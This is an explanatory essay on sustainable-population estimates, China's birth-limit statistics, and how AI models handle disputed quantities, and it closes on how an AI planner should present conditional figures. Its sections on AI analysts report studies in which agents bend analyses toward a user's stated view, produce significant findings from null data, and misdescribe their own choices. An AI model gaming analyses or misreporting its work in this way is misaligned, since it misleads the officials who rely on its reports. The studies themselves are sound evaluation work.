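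Chinese officials later said the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to a government study from the late 1990s. Its researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and actual births as births prevented, which gave 338 million. Officials then moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the fall in birth rates during the 1970s, and raised the total to 400 million.

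| Births per 1,000 people | 1970 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's line for China without birth limits | 33.4 | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Average of 16 countries with similar birth rates in 1970 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 |
| China, official figures | 33.4 | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The 1998 gap is half as large when China is compared with the 16 countries. Whyte and colleagues think even this gap overstates the policy's effect, because China's economy grew faster than those countries' economies and growth tends to lower birth rates.

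In 2017, Goodkind defended a high total, using fertility declines in other countries, including the same 16, to estimate that China's birth limits since the early 1970s had reduced its population by 360 to 520 million by 2015. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* The total can't be settled by counting, since it depends on how many children Chinese couples would have had without the limits. Even a correct total would cover all birth limits since the early 1970s, not just the one-child policy.

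The effect on the sex ratio is easier to see. Some families limited to one or two children killed newborn daughters or, more often after the mid-1980s, aborted female fetuses. About 105 boys are normally born for every 100 girls, but China's ratio reached about 121 in 2004. The policy was not the only cause. South Korea had no birth limits, but parents there also wanted sons, and the country had far too few girls around 1990.

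### A policy that outlasted its reasons

Tian later wrote that the policy was meant to last one generation and publicly called on the government to keep that promise. Fertility had fallen below replacement by the early 1990s, yet the government waited until 2016 to let all couples have two children. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, put the delay at a decade or more and blame some academics as well as politicians. Officials also had their own reasons to keep the limits. Since about 1990, a local leader who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or a job, even if the local economy did well.

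China has since switched from trying to reduce births to trying to increase them. Its population began to fall in 2022, and in 2025 it shrank by more than 3 million. The government has allowed three children since 2021 and now pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. Births still fell from about 18 million in 2016 to just under 8 million in 2025. Slightly fewer than half of the babies born in 2025 were girls, so even if each girl grows up to have two children, together they will have fewer than 8 million.

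The one-child policy does not explain all of this decline. South Korea and Taiwan reached similar or lower fertility without compulsory limits, and China might have done the same. Their experience also suggests a flaw in the last stage of Song's plan, when fertility was supposed to climb back to 2.1. In the equations, births per woman could rise as easily as they fell, but no government has yet raised fertility from about one child per woman to two.

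The UN's 2024 central projection puts China's population at about 633 million in 2100, slightly below the range Song's group recommended. The group set a target for the total population but not for its age structure. A population of 650 million that is still shrinking has many more pensioners per worker than a steady population of the same size. This is one reason the government is now spending money to keep the population from falling that far.

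## How AI models answer contested questions about quantities

No published study appears to have tested what AI models answer when asked how many people Earth can sustain, whether the world is overpopulated or what population would be best. The nearest evidence comes from tests on other subjects, such as immigration policy, stock-market records and trivia. These tests show several ways a model can settle on one figure for a disputed quantity without the user noticing, but not how often this would happen with a population limit.

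### Whether different models give the same answer

A ministry that distrusts one model's population figure can ask several others. This helps only if the models reach their answers independently, but they were probably trained on much of the same text.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, repeatedly gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

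Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison overstates how similar the models are. Two answers to the same request share its topic and format even when their ideas differ, and 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Rarer comparisons also appeared, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

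Something similar could happen when someone asks models for a single estimate of the sustainable population. If 10 billion is the most common figure in their training text, most models may give it, and their agreement would not be additional evidence for it. Asking for the full range of estimates would probably produce the other figures too.

Models can also repeat a remembered result instead of working one out. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some models given a well-known dataset on football referees recalled the published findings and never analysed the data. Bradshaw and colleagues' figure of 2.5 billion, which news outlets copied from one another, would be easy to recall in the same way.

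On other tasks, models disagree a good deal. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares models on difficult exam questions that have one right answer. Even the leading models, which had similar overall scores, gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions.

Disagreement among AI models is a poor guide to how uncertain a subject is. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared seven models' scores of the same company calls with investors on thirteen measures. Financial analysts and investors did not disagree more after the calls on which the models disagreed more, as they should have if ambiguity in the calls had caused the models' disagreement. A ministry that asks five models to estimate the sustainable population therefore can't treat the spread of their answers as a margin of error.

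### How wording changes an answer

How a ministry words its request may affect the answer as much as which model it uses. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote opposing versions of questions, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. In a separate test, they kept the question the same and described the user as liberal or conservative.

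| What differed between the two versions | Average gap on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Politically loaded terms | 0.74 |
| Assumptions built into the question | 1.14 |
| The user's stated ideology | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

The user's race, sex, age and education made little difference. The gap between versions with different built-in assumptions is harder to interpret than the others, because those versions made different claims and a model might reasonably agree with parts of both.

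Loaded terms alone sometimes reversed which side a model supported. This happened in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three commercial models. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in less than 1%.

The study measured political positions, so it doesn't show how much a numerical estimate would change. But requests about population easily combine a loaded term with an assumption. For example, the question "By how much does our country exceed its carrying capacity?" presupposes that the country has a fixed capacity and has already passed it.

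Numbers in a prompt can also influence an estimate directly. Psychologists call this anchoring. People tend to guess higher after seeing a high number, even an irrelevant one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar effects in AI models. In one, by Owusu and Feldman, models with little confidence in an answer moved towards the number in the prompt even when their original answer was accurate. No model has good grounds for confidence about the sustainable population, so a ministry that mentions 2 billion in its request may get a lower estimate than one that mentions 12 billion.

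### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

An uncertain estimate does less harm if the model makes the uncertainty clear. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested how well models do this on questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. When asked for a range that was 99% certain to contain the right order of magnitude, small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave ranges that contained it only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges were right 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty and 64% when it was asked for 99%.

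*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy in 11 models on six sets of questions. In one set, the models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and gave the chance that their guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age.

| Test | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
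| All six sets of questions | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death, to within one year | 34% | 10% |
| Age at death, all margins, reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Age at death, all margins, other models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The models were most overconfident on the hardest questions, as people usually are. In the age-at-death test, the confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, almost exactly matched their accuracy on average.

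More recent models also do fairly well. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench*. The models mostly indicated that they were guessing when a question was practically impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the study's one human tester in how closely their confidence followed their accuracy. But five models did worse than they would have by picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence.

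These results are encouraging for the stronger models now available, but they don't carry over fully to population limits. The question about the kiosk's colour had a correct answer, even if the model couldn't know it, whereas "four billion, with 80% confidence" has no clear meaning until someone has chosen a living standard. A model could be careful about its confidence without mentioning that choice.

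A model's overconfidence on this subject would also be hard to correct. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the models' ranges missed on questions with known answers, then widened later ranges to compensate. The corrected ranges contained the right answer about as often as they should. This method requires similar questions with known answers, and no planet's sustainable population is known.

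Even when a model's internal confidence matches its accuracy, its answers may not convey that confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2. The participants usually overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, for instance by adding a statement of uncertainty.

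The models in that experiment are now old, but the readers' mistake does not depend on the model. A population figure could look more reliable in a thirty-page briefing than in a single line.

### Choices inside the calculation

As well as answering questions, an AI planner writes and runs calculations, each of which needs assumptions. Suppose the rivers in the ministry's country carry 80 cubic kilometres of water a year, and each person needs 1,000 cubic metres. If the planner leaves 30% of the flow for fish and wetlands, the rivers can supply 56 million people. If it leaves 60%, they can supply 32 million. The country has 40 million people, so the line of code that sets this percentage determines whether the calculation finds the population sustainable, and a minister who reads only the summary may never learn about it.

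Experiments in which many AI agents analyse the same data show how much such choices matter. An agent is a model that can write and run code, look at the results and decide what to do next. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of stock-market records and six questions. On the yearly trend in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' answers spanned nearly 11 percentage points. About 95% of the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Both measures are reasonable, and agents that chose the same one got almost the same answer. De Wit's population estimates similarly varied with how much room he gave each person.

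Written reviews from AI reviewers did little to reduce the spread in the agents' answers. The answers became much more alike after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to copying. A planner that studies earlier government briefings might likewise copy their population figure.

People leave out such choices too. Gao and Xiao also used agents to recheck ten studies from a leading management journal, and found that the published texts mostly omitted the choices most able to overturn their conclusions. But an AI planner can try many more assumptions in an afternoon than a human team could.

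### Whether a user can steer the result

Hidden choices are more worrying if they follow the user's wishes. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving agents either a belief about the answer or an instruction to find support for it, and the two have different effects.

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models and three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions modestly, but encouraging the agents to search for supporting results changed them much more. Agents that received the strongest encouragement supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses, including many of the most biased ones, but a gap remained among those it accepted.

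Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief alone can be enough to change an AI agent's conclusions. They asked agents whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, using survey data that 42 human teams had analysed. Some agents received a short statement of a pro-immigration view and others an anti-immigration view. All were told to be rigorous, and each tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who held those views.

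The agents' working notes show how this happened. Agents on both sides first found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. An anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The gap between the two sides widened as agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report.

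Reading the final reports would not have exposed the bias, which came from the agents' choices among defensible steps. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority of reviewers passed 31.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues got a different result on the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each. Giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their average estimates or their conclusions.

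The older Claude model that Miao and colleagues used probably doesn't explain the difference, since they saw similar gaps with an OpenAI model. A likelier reason is that their agents had to pick one result out of 100, while in the other experiment Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18. If so, a ministry that insists on a single population figure gives a belief the most influence.

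In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, an explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the estimates themselves hardly changed. The agents mostly did this by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as how many estimates had to agree. A planner could likewise report every population estimate accurately and still summarize them as "overpopulated" or "room to grow", depending on what the minister seemed to want.

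Newer models still have this problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) created data in which nothing had any effect and asked four leading agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a sound test would produce one about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88%.

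An agent's account of its own work is also unreliable. In another test, GPT-6 Luna openly tried to limit its search for a good result, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose the same analysis again when the result was significant. Gunsilius and colleagues detected this by resetting the agent and rerunning it on different parts of the data. A ministry could similarly run its planner several times, with small changes to the data and the request, and compare the assumptions across runs.

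The agents in these experiments all had data relevant to the question. No dataset records sustainable populations, so a planner asked to estimate one has more freedom to choose its assumptions than those agents had.

### What developers ask of their models

AI developers have rules for how their models should handle contested subjects. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec directed the company's models to take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions fairly, and express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on contested questions, neutral rather than loaded terms, and confidence that matches the evidence.

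Both documents' general principles on honesty and uncertainty plausibly cover numbers used inside a calculation, although neither document's rules on contested subjects are written mainly for such numbers. A planner that reserves 30% of a river for wildlife without saying so has taken a side in a dispute over values, just as it would by giving an opinion in a conversation.

The companies' published tests of political even-handedness don't check which side's figures a model uses in its calculations. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A month later Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the replies. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and GPT-5 in 89%. Both tests examine written replies, so a model could pass by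 writing equally good essays for and against a smaller population and still use one side's figure in a spreadsheet.

Governments already use AI models in policy work, though the best-documented uses are simpler than writing a 150-year plan. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, a tool built by the British government, to sort public responses on regulating cosmetic procedures into themes. Officials could check the results by reading the responses. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Checking a draft regulation is harder, because it may depend on estimates of costs and benefits whose assumptions don't appear in the text.

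## Whether an AI adviser should give one figure or several conditional ones

The ministry has asked what population its plan should treat as sustainable. Its AI planner could give one figure, such as 42 million people, or several conditional estimates, each stated with the assumptions and value choices it depends on. Scientists who advise governments have long faced the same decision, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether an adviser can leave the value choices to someone else.

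### The case for one figure

A planning model needs a single number for the sustainable population. If the planner replies "between 19 and 88 million", someone on the ministry's staff has to choose one. That person may know less about the evidence than the planner, and may take the midpoint without recording the choice. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported in 2017 that bare ranges encourage motivated reasoning, in which people favour the values that suit what they already believe.

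If the adviser refused to answer, the ministry would probably keep the figure from its last plan or leave the limit out, which would make the model treat any population as sustainable.

A wide range can also make a weak estimate look as good as a strong one, since a single careless calculation can widen the range. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI models which present many answers may create false balance, and suggests stating how much support each answer has. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) raises concerns about models that settle the meaning of disputed words for their users, but accepts that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

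The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judgements of this kind. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates it with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Even if tests show that the two batches are equally likely to be sound, a sensible person might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine.

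A simple rule shows how the harm from each mistake sets the standard of evidence:

accept a claim if its probability is above A ÷ (A + R)

How probable a claim must be before the ministry accepts it depends on the harm from accepting it if it is false and the harm from rejecting it if it is true. For the claim that the country's rivers can supply 56 million people, a probability just above 50% is enough if both mistakes are equally harmful. If running out of water is nine times as bad as leaving homes unbuilt, the ministry needs a probability above 90%, even though the rivers are the same.

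If Rudner is right, a planner that states any conclusion has already weighed these harms, at least implicitly, so it might as well weigh them deliberately and give the ministry a usable figure.

### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user decide what to do. A batch of vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a physician needs more confidence in it than a vet does. No single verdict on the batch suits both, because applying the physician's standard everywhere would waste vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys.

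Different offices in the same ministry can need different levels of certainty. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rivers can supply 50 million people even in dry years. Officials who issue one-year irrigation permits can reasonably act on that, because they can correct a mistake the next year. Officials deciding whether to build a new city might want 95%. Calling a population of 50 million "sustainable" could mislead the city's planners, and calling it "unsustainable" would hold back the permit office for no good reason.

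Jeffrey acknowledged difficulties with this view. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get from evidence to a probability, and textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities. Rudner had also already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that 80% is the right degree of confidence. Jeffrey admitted that such problems might be fatal to his account, but thought they did not justify the idea that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses.

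The philosopher Gregor Betz pointed out in 2013 that advisers can be careful without giving probabilities. They can give a range, report only what is possible, or state the assumption a conclusion depends on. Betz argued that enough hedging makes a claim so unlikely to be wrong that the adviser no longer has to weigh the harm from a mistake.

Conditional population estimates are much harder to dispute than a single figure. For example, Dasgupta's model gives a sustainable population of about 3.3 billion if everyone has $20,000 a year and the economy uses nature as efficiently as it did in 2019. Someone who thinks $20,000 is far too much can still accept that statement, though they may reject the unconditional claim that Earth can sustain 3.3 billion people.

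But hedging can make a claim useless. The number of people Earth can support is almost certainly between 100 million and a trillion, but that range is too wide for the ministry to use. The statement about Dasgupta's model is secure only because it is about a model. The ministry wants to know about real rivers and fields, and careful wording can't remove the doubt about those.

There is also a political case for conditional estimates. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke distinguishes advisers partly by what they do to the range of options. An issue advocate narrows it, often to a single choice. An honest broker clarifies or widens it, as a travel website shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. Pielke accepts open advocacy but warns against "stealth" advocates, who present a preference as science. A planner that reports 3.3 billion without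 the $20,000 condition has the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

A single population figure also draws attention to a single remedy. Cohen sorts the usual proposals into a "bigger pie" (more production), "fewer forks" (fewer births) and "better manners" (less waste, corruption and inequality), and thinks the world needs all of them. A reader who learns only that the country is 5 million people over its limit will probably think first of fewer births. If the planner also shows how the limit changes with diet and irrigation, the reader can see the other remedies too.

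In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) proposes that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages for different goals. The ministry's planner could draft one plan that protects wild rivers and another that expands farm exports.

According to *Devaluing Science* in The New Atlantis, an honest broker also has no stake in the outcome. An AI planner has no financial stake, but experiments have shown that a user's stated beliefs can change an AI agent's conclusions. Pielke thinks committees make the best honest brokers because every individual has biases and gaps in knowledge. Several copies of one model would be a poor substitute for a committee because they would probably share the same biases and gaps.

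### Choosing the conditions

Critics of Jeffrey and Betz reply that scientists make value judgements long before they write up their results. Douglas's main example in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers gave rats one of three doses or none, and after two years examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

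Some of the slides were ambiguous. Counting doubtful cases as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while ignoring them could leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. An industry-sponsored re-examination found less cancer and helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Hedging the final result would not have removed the judgements that went into the data.

Douglas also takes up Rudner's answer to Jeffrey, which is that an estimate of uncertainty can be wrong, so somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Reporting the uncertainty therefore moves the value judgement to an earlier step, where people are less likely to notice it.

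Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid such judgements for practical reasons, which include the form in which they have to communicate their results. If the ministry wants a table that fits on one page, for example, the planner has to decide which rows to leave out. That choice can matter a great deal. The rounded version of Dasgupta's model gives these results for different sets of living standards:

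| Incomes listed | People at each income | Middle figure |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000, $10,000, $20,000 | 50 billion, 12.5 billion, 3.1 billion | 12.5 billion |
| $10,000, $20,000, $40,000 | 12.5 billion, 3.1 billion, 0.8 billion | 3.1 billion |
| $20,000, $40,000, $80,000 | 3.1 billion, 0.8 billion, 0.2 billion | 0.8 billion |

Every figure in the table comes from the same model. Even for a reader who trusts the middle of the table, the top row gives a figure 16 times as large as the bottom row.

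Listing every assumption that some expert defends would not solve this. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, points out that people with an interest in a policy can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a reasonable-sounding case for it. Without a standard for which assumptions to include, a planner would let lobbyists add their own.

Stamenkovic (2024) reports that philosophers of science now give outside values a larger role in every phase of research than they once did. Douglas and Steele are probably right that no useful answer is free of values, but several conditional estimates are better than a single figure without conditions. If the table gives estimates for $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, a minister can ask what happens at $15,000, a question that seeing only "3.1 billion" would give no reason to ask. Douglas wants scientists to discuss their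 value judgements openly, and stating the conditions lets them do so.

### Which estimates belong in the answer

AI researchers use the term "pluralism" for a model's ability to reflect more than one view. Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of it, and the ministry would get a quite different answer under each.

| Form of pluralism | What the ministry would get |
|---|---|
| Overton | All the reasonable estimates in one reply |
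| Steerable | The estimate that follows from a living standard or outlook it specifies |
| Distributional | One estimate per reply, each appearing as often as a chosen group of people would give it |

The Overton form is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train models to present a spectrum of reasonable answers instead of just one. The Overton form suits the planner's first reply, and the steerable form suits follow-up questions. The distributional form is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but the popularity of an estimate is not evidence about physical limits such as river flow.

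*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such a list needs two checks:

coverage = defensible views the model lists ÷ all defensible views

validity = defensible views the model lists ÷ all views the model lists

Suppose five population estimates are defensible, and a planner lists eight estimates, including four of those five. Its coverage, the share of defensible estimates it lists, is 80%. Its validity, the share of its list that is defensible, is 50%. The planner could raise its coverage to 100% by listing every published estimate, but its validity would fall sharply. The paper counts a view as defensible if people support it or regard it as reasonable. That standard is too loose for population estimates, because many people may repeat a figure that came from a faulty calculation.

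### One planner advising many governments

Advice from a single source can be riskier for the world than for any one country that takes it. Suppose a hundred governments each have a separate adviser, and each adviser has a 10% chance of badly overestimating what the country's farmland can produce. About ten governments will store too little grain, and the other ninety can sell them some. If all hundred rely on the same planner, the average number of mistaken governments is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that every government makes the mistake at once and nobody has grain to sell.

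Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this danger a "monoculture of advice". They draw on earlier work which found that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it improves each user's decisions. They say that studies have not yet shown how often people hand over important decisions to AI. They also suggest that varied prompts, culturally diverse models and adversarial checking could make advice less uniform.

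Values can spread the way errors do. If one AI planner always leaves 30% of a river for wildlife, a hundred countries may adopt that share without debating it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that people who treat a model's output as neutral information will unknowingly take on its values, and that their later decisions will become training data for new models.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how such a choice can become hard to reverse, because institutions come to depend on one meaning of a disputed word once it has spread through documents and software. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", a phrase from a new state law. The Bible is a borderline case, and a yes-or-no answer hides that. "Sustainable" and "a reasonable standard of living" leave at least as much room for interpretation.

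Tailoring the answer to each government would reduce the uniformity but could cause confusion. Two countries that share a river might each receive a "sustainable" level of water use, based on different assumptions about how much water fish need, and discover in negotiations that the two levels are incompatible. Stating the conditions would prevent this misunderstanding but could make agreement harder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that diplomats sometimes keep a clause vague so that everyone can sign it. That may work for a treaty, but engineers need a specific height to build a dam.

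Regulators would also need to compare the planners' assumptions, not just their results. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one area it studied, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's decision process. Similarly, two planners might both report 42 million, one by assuming a frugal diet and the other by allowing the rivers to run nearly dry.

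The case for conditional estimates is stronger when many people use the same planner. Jeffrey's objection to a single verdict becomes more serious as more people use that verdict. Pielke also notes that honest brokers are sometimes unnecessary, because advocacy groups together may already cover the options. A hundred advisers giving different figures would cover them in much the same way, but a single planner giving everyone the same figure would not.

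### Why averaging doesn't help

A planner under pressure to give one figure might average the estimates. If it gives equal weight to estimates of 3 billion and 12 billion, the result depends on which quantity it averages.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the populations | (3 + 12) ÷ 2 | 7.5 billion |
| Take the geometric mean | √(3 × 12) | 6 billion |
| Average the share of Earth each person uses | 2 ÷ (1/3 + 1/12) | 4.8 billion |

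Averaging the estimates of 3 billion and 12 billion gives 7.5 billion, which doesn't correspond to any living standard that either side proposed. It is far too many people with high incomes if 3 billion is the right figure for them, and it leaves room for another 4.5 billion people with modest incomes if 12 billion is right for those.

Averaging works when people measure the same thing and make independent errors. If one hydrologist puts a river's flow at 76 cubic kilometres a year and another puts it at 84, 80 is a sensible estimate.

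Even when a dispute is purely factual, an average can hide the possibilities that matter. Suppose a geological survey will show that an aquifer holds enough water for either 3 million people or 12 million, with equal probability. The average is 7.5 million, which is not one of the possible results. The planner should report both possibilities with their probabilities.

### When to use probabilities

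A single probability distribution gives the chance of each possible outcome. It is appropriate when there is a long record or a well-tested model, as there often is for next year's rainfall, but it is much harder to justify for a river's flow in 2150. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, points out that scientists need to know a great deal before they can defend a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39. Climate scientists don't know exactly which processes to include in their models or how to represent some of them, and the models may omit important undiscovered causes.

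The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, often uses broad categories. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. In its 2007 report, the IPCC judged that warming in each emissions scenario was likely to fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the main models. Several studies had given narrower ranges a 90% probability. The IPCC widened the range and stated less confidence to account for the studies' limitations.

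Parker argues that broad categories also reduce the influence of values on an estimate. A modeller's choice of which process to add next may move a precise probability from 0.72 to 0.75, but the IPCC would call both "likely". Parker acknowledges that using broad categories doesn't fully answer Rudner and Douglas, because someone still has to decide that a category is accurate enough.

When experts disagree about which model is right, the planner can report a set of distributions, one for each credible model. Suppose a country's rivers carry 60 cubic kilometres of water in a dry year. One climate model gives an 85% chance that dry years will be no worse than that for the rest of the century, and another gives 55%. If the planner has no good reason to prefer either model, it should report a range of 55% to 85%.

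The ministry can still use that answer. An official who needs a 50% chance can go ahead, because both models give a higher chance. An official who needs 90% should not rely on the rivers. For an official who needs 70%, the evidence is inconclusive, and the ministry has to decide how cautious to be.

Value choices need different treatment from both kinds of uncertainty.

| Question | How to report the answer |
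|---|---|
| How much rain will fall next year? | One probability distribution |
| How much water will the rivers carry in 2150? | A set of distributions, one for each credible model |
| How much meat will people eat in 2060? | A forecast, probably with a wide range |
| How much water should people leave for fish? | A separate estimate for each choice, with no probabilities |

A planner can estimate the chance that people will eat more beef, and the ministry can check the forecast later. But the planner can't establish by measurement that there is a 60% chance that fish deserve half the river. Officials may give some weight to each side of a moral dispute, as some philosophers recommend. They should choose the weights themselves, because a planner that builds them into a probability distribution makes a political decision look like a forecast.

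### How people respond to uncertainty

A 2020 study by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as advisers sometimes fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including visitors to the BBC News website, stating uncertainty only slightly reduced trust in a number and its source. Most of the loss occurred when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of numbers.

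Readers also misunderstand words for probability. In a 2014 study of 25 samples of people in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A reader may therefore take "very likely" to mean much less than 90%. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought interpretations closer to the intended meaning, so the planner should print both.

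People also seem willing to read more than their own side of an argument. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers took one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the participant's own side. Opposing groups' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average.

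This suggests that a minister who hopes for a low population figure might still accept a table that includes high ones. But Stray and colleagues measured approval, not whether people understood an answer or made better decisions with it. They also studied disputes about values, so the result may not apply to a table of quantities.

### Answering the ministry

A poor reply might read: "Earth's sustainable population is 7.5 billion. Your country's share is 36 million, so it exceeds its carrying capacity by 11%." The arithmetic is correct, but 7.5 billion is an average of estimates for different living standards, the national share is calculated as if people lived where the water is, and "carrying capacity" depends on how much is left for wildlife, which the reply doesn't state. Listing 65 published estimates and concluding that experts disagree would be accurate but no more useful.

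The good reply below uses invented figures for the country. They follow from one formula:

people = river flow × share people may take ÷ water each person needs

> The table shows how many people, in millions, the country's rivers could supply year after year, including water for farms and industry. It gives several figures because the answer depends on how people live. The figures are not a forecast and should not determine how many people the water system is built to serve. The rivers carry 80 cubic kilometres of water in an average year and 60 in a dry one. All the figures leave 30% of the flow for fish and wetlands, exclude groundwater, and assume that the country imports about as much food as it exports. Better irrigation would cut water use per person by a fifth.

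| Way of living (water per person each year with present technology) | Present technology, average year | Present technology, dry year | Better irrigation, average year | Better irrigation, dry year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little meat (800 cubic metres) | 70 | 53 | 88 | 66 |
| Present habits (1,000 cubic metres) | 56 | **42** | 70 | 53 |
| More meat and larger gardens (1,250 cubic metres) | 45 | 34 | 56 | 42 |

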